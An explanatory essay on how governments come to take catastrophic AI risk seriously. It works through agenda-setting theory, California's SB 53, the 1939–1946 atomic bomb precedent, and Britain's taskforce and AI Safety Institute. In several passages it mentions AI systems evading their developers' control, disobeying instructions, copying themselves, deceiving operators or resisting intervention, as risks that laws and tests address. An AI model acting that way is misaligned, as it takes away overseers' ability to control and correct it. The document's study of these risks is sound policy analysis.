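# How governments come to take catastrophic AI risk seriously, and how their first policies take shape

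## Catastrophic AI risk and how an issue reaches a government's agenda

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or enables mass death, enormous damage or a lasting loss of human control. Until a few years ago, most officials treated the idea as science fiction. By December 2026, the White House was reviewing the most capable AI models before their release, and members of the US Congress had proposed laws that would let the government block a release. Political scientists have studied for decades how problems reach a government's agenda, mainly using other cases such as oil spills, epidemics and missile defence. Their theories lead to conflicting expectations about AI, and AI policy now has enough history to check some of them.

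### What counts as a catastrophe

Writers on catastrophic AI risk usually have three routes to catastrophe in mind. The first is misuse, in which somebody uses a model to make a weapon or to attack computer systems that a society depends on. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop or correct them. The third is cascading failure, in which a fault in one place spreads through everything connected to it. This can happen without misuse or loss of control. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a cyber disruption that spreads until it compromises safety procedures in biological laboratories.

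Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also include war between great powers over AI and a permanent global dictatorship. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an eventual worldwide halt to advanced AI development, and they think building superhuman systems soon would probably cause human extinction. Many AI researchers reject that forecast.

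None of this is precise enough for a statute. When California's legislators passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, they had to settle on wording that a court could apply. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

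- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The legislators also had to define "frontier model". The term ordinarily means a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at its time, which is too vague for a company to tell whether the law applies to its model. The legislators therefore used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, and set it at 10^26 operations.

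The casualty threshold was a drafting choice. It was more than 100 people in an earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill and had fallen to 50 by the Assembly's September 2025 analysis. Both figures are closer to the toll of an airliner crash than to human extinction. That probably helped politically, because legislators could vote for the definition without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

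The wording has gaps. It seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a hacker closely steers the model, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human supervision. It also excludes damage that builds up over many small incidents and harm from models below the compute threshold, although the legislators conceded in their findings that smaller models might need further legislation later. A cascading failure counts only if it involves one of the listed acts.

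### Why governments find the risk hard to act on

An official worried about AI catastrophe cannot point to a record of past disasters, as a transport minister can with crashes, because the worst harms have not happened. The official must ask companies to accept a burden now to guard against a loss that may never come. Mengesha describes this as a standard public-good problem in politics, in which everyone benefits a little from preparation but the burden falls on the few firms that have to slow down, narrow a release or pay for standby capacity. Other dangerous industries developed their emergency arrangements over decades of practice, including through accidents. Mengesha argues that governments would have to build such arrangements for AI before the accidents that usually prompt them.

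Experts also disagree about how likely catastrophe is and where the danger threshold lies. The second disagreement may be more harmful than it appears. Mengesha points to laboratory games modelled on climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a disastrous threshold. When the players do not know where the threshold is, their contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. A game with a few players is weak evidence about governments, but it helps explain how people who all fear an outcome can fail to pay to prevent it.

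A government trying to assess AI risk relies on the firms it might restrain, or on their disaffected staff, for its facts. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, and outsiders mostly learn what developers choose to publish. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees released an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A California State Assembly analysis of an AI bill that preceded SB 53 quotes the letter's complaint that companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know of AI's risks. The legislators who passed SB 53 similarly found that the major developers had begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

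Competition discourages restraint in AI development. A state that slows its own developers may let another state take the lead, and regulators worry about driving the industry offshore. Companies face the same pressure from their competitors. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if a competitor passes a dangerous capability threshold without those safeguards.

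### How a problem gets attention

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the premise that policymakers face more problems than they have the attention or resources to address. Most problems therefore never reach the agenda, and governments never adopt some of the proposals that do. Because reaching the agenda and passing a law are separate steps, a theory that explains the first may not help explain the second.

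The best-known account of how issues reach a government's agenda and how policies take shape is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He described three streams, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues summarise in *During Disaster* (2021). The problem stream contains the troubles competing for officials' attention, and the policy stream contains the solutions people are already proposing. The politics stream contains the partisan make-up of the government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which action is possible.

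In this picture, the solution often exists before anyone in power sees the problem. Policy entrepreneurs are people who invest time and reputation in getting a particular proposal adopted. Kingdon writes that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in the Power to Persuade blog's *Tips for policy success*). They have to act quickly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them, because attention may shift to a different problem before anyone has solved the first.

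If Kingdon's account holds for AI, the first measures after an alarm should resemble proposals that already existed, whether or not they suit the alarm. An analyst can find his three streams behind almost any law in hindsight, so a better test is whether the proposal is older than the event that led to its adoption, as his account implies. Cases where officials became alarmed first and then devised a remedy from scratch count against it. The account may also apply less well outside the US federal government, which Kingdon was describing. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that his separate streams partly reflected an American division of labour, in which the president raised problems and the bureaucracy produced solutions. In a parliamentary system or a one-party state, the same people may do both.

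### Focusing events and warning shots

Kingdon thought that a problem usually needs a push from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience to get noticed. He called these pushes focusing events. In 1997, Thomas Birkland defined the term more narrowly so that researchers could measure it. A potential focusing event, in his definition, is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals that it could do so, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

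Writers on AI call a focusing event a "warning shot", and Mengesha treats the two terms as equivalent. Mengesha reports that many researchers expect stringent, costly measures to become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near-misses. A near-miss can qualify as a focusing event because Birkland's definition includes events that reveal a future harm.

History only partly supports this expectation. DeLeo and colleagues cite two strong cases. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed aviation security worldwide. School shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy, because the subject is bitterly contested and each camp promotes its own version of the problem. Research they review also suggests that policy windows tend to open after experience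 of a problem has accumulated, rather than after a single event. A new law passed after a disaster doesn't necessarily show that anyone learned from it, since many such laws simply give more money to existing institutions.

AI incidents may make poor focusing events for another reason. A company's testers can know about a dangerous capability for months before a minister hears of it, and the victims of an automated cyberattack may be scattered across the world, leaving no single damaged place to film. An epidemic could be a closer parallel. DeLeo and colleagues studied mentions of COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, which records speeches in the US Congress, from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 had a profound effect on both, yet it doesn't meet Birkland's definition because it was neither sudden nor local, and experts had expected something like it.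 Officials tend to learn of slow crises through indicators, the statistics that document a worsening problem. When indicators accumulate fast enough, as they did in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the effect is much like that of a sudden disaster.

For AI, the indicators might be models' scores on hacking tests, or the number of agents that disobey instructions. If a government tightened its rules because of such figures alone, without any incident, that would show that a warning shot is unnecessary. We would also know that a warning shot is not enough if a sudden, harmful and well-publicised incident did not change the government's agenda.

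### After the alarm

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the issue is important and unsolved. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists his five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, the problem exists but few people care. Next comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", followed by a growing awareness of what real progress would cost, and then a gradual decline of interest. In the final, post-problem stage, the public has moved on.

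Downs thought public interest in an issue was likely to fade if solving it would require a majority or a powerful minority to give up something they benefit from, and if the issue wasn't dramatic enough to hold an audience. Simonpoli (2023) attributes the second condition to news having to compete with other entertainment for people's time. AI meets the first condition, given the money and convenience at stake. It hardly meets the second, because few policy subjects are as easy to dramatise, so public interest might last longer than Downs's account suggests.

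If Downs is right, AI policy should surge and then weaken once it becomes clear how much serious measures would demand. Peters and Hogwood tested his cycle against the organisational history of the US government and found that reorganisation peaks during the height of public concern or just after it, so a wave of alarm is likely to leave new offices behind. Birkland disagrees with Downs about what those offices are worth, because he thinks events can produce lasting change in institutions and attitudes. If AI measures grew stronger over several years while public interest fell, that would support Birkland's view.

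In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described policy as staying stable for years or decades and then changing drastically in short bursts, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Cairney, in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, traces it to limited attention, because decision-makers cannot consider every issue at once and so ignore most of them. Neglected subjects stay with a small circle of specialists and interested parties, which Baumgartner and Jones called a policy monopoly. The monopoly depends on a shared image of the subject, such as nuclear power as cheap energy, and it ends when outsiders replace that image and move the decision elsewhere.

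Most governments first treated AI as a matter of innovation and growth, handled by science and commerce ministries. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, the large change in policy should come suddenly, when security officials take over the subject, and it might reverse earlier policy. Rules that grew slightly firmer each year under the same departments would be evidence against their theory. The theory is of little use for predicting when the change will happen.

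### When officials turn to experts

These accounts leave open where officials get their understanding of an unfamiliar danger. The American political scientist Peter Haas gave one answer in 1992 with his work on epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who share beliefs about a problem's causes and remedies. Officials turn to these networks when they are uncertain. One would expect the experts' influence to be large on a subject as technical as AI.

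Experts' influence on the agenda should also depend on whether they agree with one another. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues this from two historical cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists and social scientists jointly opposed anti-ballistic missile systems because they thought such defences would destabilise nuclear deterrence. They kept to a few concrete goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public dispute between leading figures in 2003 led to a caricature of the field, and researchers missed the chance to win political support for responsible development. The two cases suggest that agreement helps, but the scientists were not solely responsible for the treaty, which also suited two governments facing an expensive arms race.

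Stix and Maas warned that if AI researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, kept quarreling with those concerned with far more capable future systems, policymakers might come to treat both sides as interest groups. If Haas's theory is right, divided AI experts should have little effect. Cases in which one faction got its way while the field was still divided would count against the theory, because they would suggest that having access to policymakers and a draft policy ready matters more than consensus.

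### What a government can do first

Once officials have decided to respond, they can choose among measures of very different strength. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Measure | What it involves | What happens to a developer that does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Officials declare that the risk is real | Nothing |
| Voluntary commitment | A company makes a public promise to a government | Embarrassment, but no legal penalty |
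| Testing institute | A state body examines advanced models and advises ministers | Usually nothing, since most institutes rely on companies for access |
| Disclosure duty | The law requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents | Fines |
| Mandatory testing | The law requires an examination for dangerous capabilities | Penalties, and in stricter versions a delayed release |
| Licensing | A company needs official approval to train or release a model | It may not proceed |
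| Halt | The state forbids frontier development for a time or indefinitely | The state shuts the work down |

SB 53 is on the fourth rung. According to the text in AGORA, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The act carries civil penalties but does not require developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

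The step from disclosure to licensing is bigger than it looks in the table. A company under a disclosure duty has to inform the state, but still decides for itself whether its model is safe enough. Licensing gives that decision to the state, which then needs staff who can judge a model. This is one reason a testing institute can be important even without legal power. Governments can adopt these measures in any order, and can later return to weaker ones.

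Alarm does not have to lead to restraint, either. Barnett and Scher describe four courses that states might take, and only one ends in a coordinated halt. In the other three, governments continue with light regulation, states threaten to sabotage one another's projects, or the United States decides the technology is so dangerous that it must have it first and races to build it under state control. Barnett and Scher consider all three unacceptably risky. To make a halt possible, they recommend that governments prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop AI development on demand, before there is any agreement to use it.

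## The atomic bomb, 1939–1946: slow attention and a failed first plan

Writers on AI governance use the atomic bomb as a precedent more than any other, because the American and British archives are largely open and the outcome is known. Between 1939 and 1941, a small group of physicists tried to convince officials that a weapon nobody had built could destroy a city. In 1946, after atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government proposed that an international body take control of the technology, but the Soviet Union would not agree.

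### A letter and $6,000

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei. The resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented radium for an experiment. In March 1939 he and a colleague at Columbia University detected the neutrons.

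The experts disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility of a chain reaction. Szilard recalls in *America 1938 through November 1940* that the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi called it a remote possibility, by which he meant ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it may kill you. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

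Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 2, 1939. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He hedged heavily in the passage on weapons, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reproduces. He called extremely powerful bombs "conceivable -- though much less certain" than a new source of power, and wrote that one carried by boat might destroy a whole port. He gave no figure for the bomb's weight or cost, and did not say when it might be built.

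According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), the US Department of Energy's short history, Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt, did not get a meeting to deliver the letter until October 11. The president was noncommittal and worried about money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. A week later, in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein* (Roosevelt 1939), the president wrote that he had convened a board to investigate. Roosevelt therefore acted within days of meeting Sachs, and the delay came afterwards.

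The board, under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, recommended on November 1 that the government buy four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account published in 1945, that the board explicitly mentioned a bomb. The government provided its first money, $6,000, in February 1940. Szilard called that sum the product of a "comedy of errors", because he had wanted official recognition to help him raise private funds. By his account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction between June 1939 and April 1940.

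Officials then set up a technical subcommittee of the physicists most interested in the problem, and its chairman announced at the first meeting that he would dissolve it. As Szilard remembered it, the reason was that Congress might investigate if the government spent half a million dollars and no chain reaction followed, and it would then look bad that the advice had come from recent immigrants. The officials had accepted that the danger might be real, but they were protecting themselves against the more likely outcome that it was not.

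### A weight, a cost and a date

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two other refugee physicists working in Birmingham, wrote a short paper for the British government. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) stated that about one pound of the rare isotope uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite, and that the cost of separating it was "certainly not prohibitive". They argued that separation would take at least several months, so a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. They also wrote that no shelter would protect against the bomb and that the best reply was to threaten to use a similar one. They admitted that their one real uncertainty was the critical size, the amount needed for an explosion, and proposed an early experiment to settle it.

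*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a physicist's reanalysis, finds that Frisch and Peierls's estimate of a pound of uranium-235 was far too low but that their reasoning was fundamentally sound. Britain set up a group of scientists, codenamed MAUD, to check their work. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant to make three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. According to the industrial firms it had consulted, the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

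In Washington the report went to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research and reported directly to Roosevelt. Bush had twice asked the National Academy of Sciences whether uranium work would pay off in the war. In May its reviewers reported that a bomb could not be expected before 1945, and in July they could not promise any immediate use. The British draft arrived days after the July report. On October 9 Bush took the findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. A third Academy review, this one on the bomb itself, broadly confirmed the British conclusions, and Roosevelt approved the work in January 1942.

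*The MAUD Report*, a page from the US energy department's technical information office (OSTI), attributes the report's influence to concrete plans from scientists whom Washington trusted. The plans probably mattered more than the scientists' standing, because the Academy's panel also had prestige, with members including the Nobel laureates Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, and it had reported to the same man in the same month without persuading him. But other things had also changed since 1939: France had fallen, Lawrence had been lobbying hard for faster work, and science now had an office with direct access to the president.

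The estimates that persuaded Bush were poor forecasts. The first test came in July 1945, and the whole American project cost about $1.9 billion, though that paid for far more than one separation plant. But the estimates turned a frightening possibility into a decision an official could make, with a budget and a deadline.

Roosevelt gave Bush this instruction two months before Pearl Harbor and almost four years before anyone had seen an atomic explosion. Officials did not need to see the danger demonstrated first, at least with a war already under way in Europe. But Frisch, Peierls and the MAUD Committee were offering a government a weapon, and departments are much less likely to want responsibility for a proposal for restraint.

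### The plan for an international owner

The idea of restraint also predated Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the main study of this episode for AI governance, traces it to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. In 1944, Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. He believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

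In September 1944, Bush and his colleague James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years and suggested sharing scientific information under international inspection. In June 1945, a group of project scientists sent the government the Franck Report, one of several warnings that an arms race was likely and that there was no atomic secret to keep.

This only partly fits Kingdon's account of ready-made solutions. The general remedy existed before August 1945, but the detailed plan did not, because secrecy kept most of the people who might have written it from knowing there was a problem.

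In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, needed a proposal to present there. He also wanted to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. He appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. The committee had to work quickly, and it turned to a panel of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer taught the others how a bomb worked and then wrote much of the committee's report.

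The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while states kept research and civilian power stations under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would rely on transparency and cooperation, with no immediate punishments.

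A weakness of the plan was the consultants' hope that they could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, making it useless for bombs and therefore safe to leave with states. They acknowledged that a capable state might reverse the process. Other scientists criticized the idea within weeks, and denaturing never worked.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. On June 14, 1946, he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005), then proposed a plan noticeably tougher than the report's. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with his own plan.

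| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plants | The Authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | States keep them |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end of a series of stages | The same, with a survey of Soviet resources as the first stage | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
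| Violations | No automatic punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Each state punishes offenders under its own law |
| Security Council veto | No provision to remove it | Abolished on atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch spent much of his effort opposing the veto, which let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block action. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, thought this was a mistake, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Council's rules said. Wallace thought the order of the stages mattered more. The Soviet Union could bargain with two things, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States disclosed anything.

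In December 1946 the commission voted for Baruch's plan by ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) reports that the UN dissolved the commission in 1952 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a far weaker body, was founded in 1957.

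### Why it failed

Baruch's terms made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept, but most of what the Soviets objected to was already in the milder Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Under that plan, too, foreigners would have entered Soviet territory and the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study appears in the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), plausibly conclude that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

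The evidence that Soviet aims were the main cause is stronger. Historians think Stalin committed fully to building his own bomb after August 1945, months before Truman appointed Baruch. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. But historians have had much less access to Soviet records than to American ones, and nobody formally proposed the gentler plan to Stalin.

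Secrecy helps explain why the American offer was so cautious. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually told people that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush, Conant and Szilard had better estimates, but secrecy rules stopped them from making their case, and few people could contradict Groves, who had seen all the files. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to bargain it away. They also didn't know how few bombs the country had. In January 1946 military planners wrote a war plan requiring 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Still, better information in Washington would not have changed Stalin's mind.

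The timing was bad. In February and March 1946, as Oppenheimer's panel was writing, the press revealed a Soviet spy ring, and the American diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" arguing against cooperation with Moscow. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Approaching Stalin before Hiroshima, as Bohr wanted, is the one alternative that the evidence on Stalin doesn't rule out, since he fully committed to building a bomb only later. But his spies were already inside the American project, and there is no way to test whether an earlier approach would have worked.

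Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even without one of its causes. They put most weight on a problem that no treaty wording could have solved. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb, and the Soviets knew it. That seems right, and it makes the dreadful American policy process matter less than it first appears to.

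### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson is encouraging. The only country that had the atomic bomb adopted as official policy a proposal that would normally have looked naive, that an international body should own an entire industry. They attribute this to a spectacular technology arriving when there was a general sense that ordinary politics had failed. But much of the support was shallow. Hard-headed officials backed the plan because it was popular, or because they expected to blame Moscow when it collapsed, and they dropped it within months.

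They also find that technical experts shaped the content of proposals but had very little power over what happened next. Oppenheimer could write the plan because nobody else on the committee understood the physics. He had no say in the choice of Baruch, and Truman had dismissed him as a "cry-baby scientist" after one meeting. Groves had access to the president but was wrong about the most important number. This is an awkward case for anyone who expects influence to follow from expert consensus, as in Haas's work on epistemic communities, because access mattered more than accuracy.

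Other writers draw different lessons from the same failure, and one case isn't enough to show which is right. Boudreaux argues that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, which applies directly to any American plan for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), also covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, want to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control. Signore Galilei concludes nearly the opposite, that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

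The comparison with AI is also weak in several ways. Governments paid for and owned the early nuclear work, so an agreement between states would have covered all the important developers. Private companies develop most AI and sell it across the economy, so a government that restrains them gives up income as well as military advantage. By 1946 people had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, whereas the worst harms from AI are still predictions. In that respect officials dealing with AI are closer to Roosevelt in 1939 than to Truman in 1946, and the MAUD report may be a more useful precedent for them than the Baruch Plan.

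Uranium was scarce and heavy, so inspectors could hope to account for it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Even uranium proved harder to account for than the Americans believed. Groves claimed in December 1945 that a trust set up by the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's output. He assumed the Soviets had too little high-grade ore to build a bomb soon, but they found enough to test one within four years.

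## The United Kingdom, 2021–2026: a summit and a testing institute, but no law

In 1940 Britain acted on the danger of an atomic bomb because it was at war and stood to gain a weapon. It had no comparable reason to act quickly on AI in 2023, and no AI system had caused a disaster. Yet within about seven months of announcing a deliberately light-touch AI policy, the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded the first state institute for testing advanced models. At the end of 2026, Britain still had no law requiring developers to show anyone a model before releasing it.

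### Ten weeks from light touch to a summit

In September 2021 Boris Johnson's government published the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan mostly about investment, skills and persuading businesses to use AI. The strategy said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that is at least as capable as people at most tasks but does not pursue the aims its makers intended. It promised that officials would assess such risks, but the promise had little effect before 2023.

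Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on March 29, 2023, proposing five principles for AI (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress) that existing regulators would apply in their own fields, with no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Officials call this approach regulation at the point of use. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications answers to the financial regulator, and a hospital that uses it to read scans answers to the medical one, but no regulator is responsible for the general-purpose model that both may have bought.

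The white paper was out of date almost at once. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the paper's publication, and a week after that release a large group of researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. On May 24 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later, in Washington, he announced that Britain would host an AI safety summit.

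No accident or attack prompted the United Kingdom to act. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The Sputnik comparison is fair, because the satellite harmed nobody either. A government can therefore put catastrophic AI risk on its agenda without a harmful incident, though a shock of some kind probably helps.

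The first measures fit Kingdon's account of solutions that exist before the problem gets attention. In April, a month before Sunak's meeting, the government had announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models. It copied the idea from the taskforce that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The main purpose then was to give Britain its own capability in the technology. After the alarm, ministers kept the money and the structure but changed the purpose. Testing had been proposed even earlier, in 2021, when the researchers Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark called for governments to build their own capacity to measure AI systems. Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the three companies Sunak met.

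In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had written in the *Financial Times* that spring that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and that governments should slow them down. The appointment was unusual because the government's own policy, then less than three months old, contained neither that warning nor that recommendation.

Sunak also had ordinary political reasons for holding a summit. He said he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and Britain was looking for a new role after leaving the European Union. A summit gave it one without a fight in Parliament or with the companies. These reasons probably explain how quickly he acted as much as fear of AI does.

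### What the taskforce built

When Hogarth arrived, his department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. That September, 11 weeks into its work, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined frontier experience, compared with Rajkumar's three. It had hired from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety nonprofits, and Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, was to be its research director. Its director came from the prime minister's private office, and Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the man who ran the atomic bomb project.

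The advisory board brought together AI researchers and security officials, two groups that seldom met. The researchers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions. The officials included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser for intelligence. The taskforce also formed partnerships so that it would not have to build every test itself. One partner was ARC Evals, a nonprofit later renamed METR, which had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on the risk of cyberattacks, and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on AI's effects on society.

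Many of these people came from a network that already worried about catastrophic risk. In 2023 its members were arguing publicly with researchers who thought the subject distracted from existing harms. One side staffed the new body despite this disagreement, which counts against the expectation, drawn from Haas, that experts have influence when they agree. Hogarth's recruits had expertise the government lacked and could start immediately.

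Hogarth argued in the progress report that without a neutral tester, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". But the government had no frontier models of its own and no legal power to demand access to anyone else's, so it relied on promises. Sunak had announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI would give the taskforce deep access to their models. Ministers could have asked Parliament for a power to compel access, but a bill would have taken a year or more, and Sunak thought legislation premature. When he announced the taskforce's permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in October 2023, he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

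The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote the consequences into AISI's founding document. AISI would not be a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe, it would have no responsibility for decisions about release, and it would exchange information with companies on a voluntary basis. Its tests would cover four areas:

- capabilities that help malicious users, for example with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons;
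- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of a model's safeguards against people trying to break them;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

A year later, *Our First Year*, by two of AISI's leaders, Ilott and Leung, described how the testing worked. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat then spent longer probing the model through realistic scenarios. In "human uplift" studies, which resembled medical trials, novices or students attempted potentially harmful tasks with the help of AI, so testers could measure how much difference it made. AISI also gave away its testing software, Inspect, which other governments and some of the leading developers adopted.

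AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, but that figure doesn't show how often developers gave it early access, because it does not separate models tested before release from those already public. In May 2024, according to Wired-Gov, a committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access before release, contrary to what they had agreed at the summit. By November, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with AISI on testing their most advanced models. Voluntary access therefore worked, at least with those three, but the companies set the terms.

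### Bletchley and the summits that followed

The summit took place on November 1 and 2, 2023, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that powerful AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned an international scientific report on AI risk, led by Bengio. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that states should help test models before and after release.

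This put catastrophic risk, for the first time, into a diplomatic text that two rival powers had accepted. The text imposed no duties. The hosts of later summits gave them different names and priorities.

| Summit | Main result | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | A declaration on catastrophic risk and a voluntary plan for testing | China signed the declaration but did not join the testing plan |
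| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | A ministerial statement on dangerous capabilities, and safety commitments from 16 companies | China did not sign the ministerial statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the commitments |
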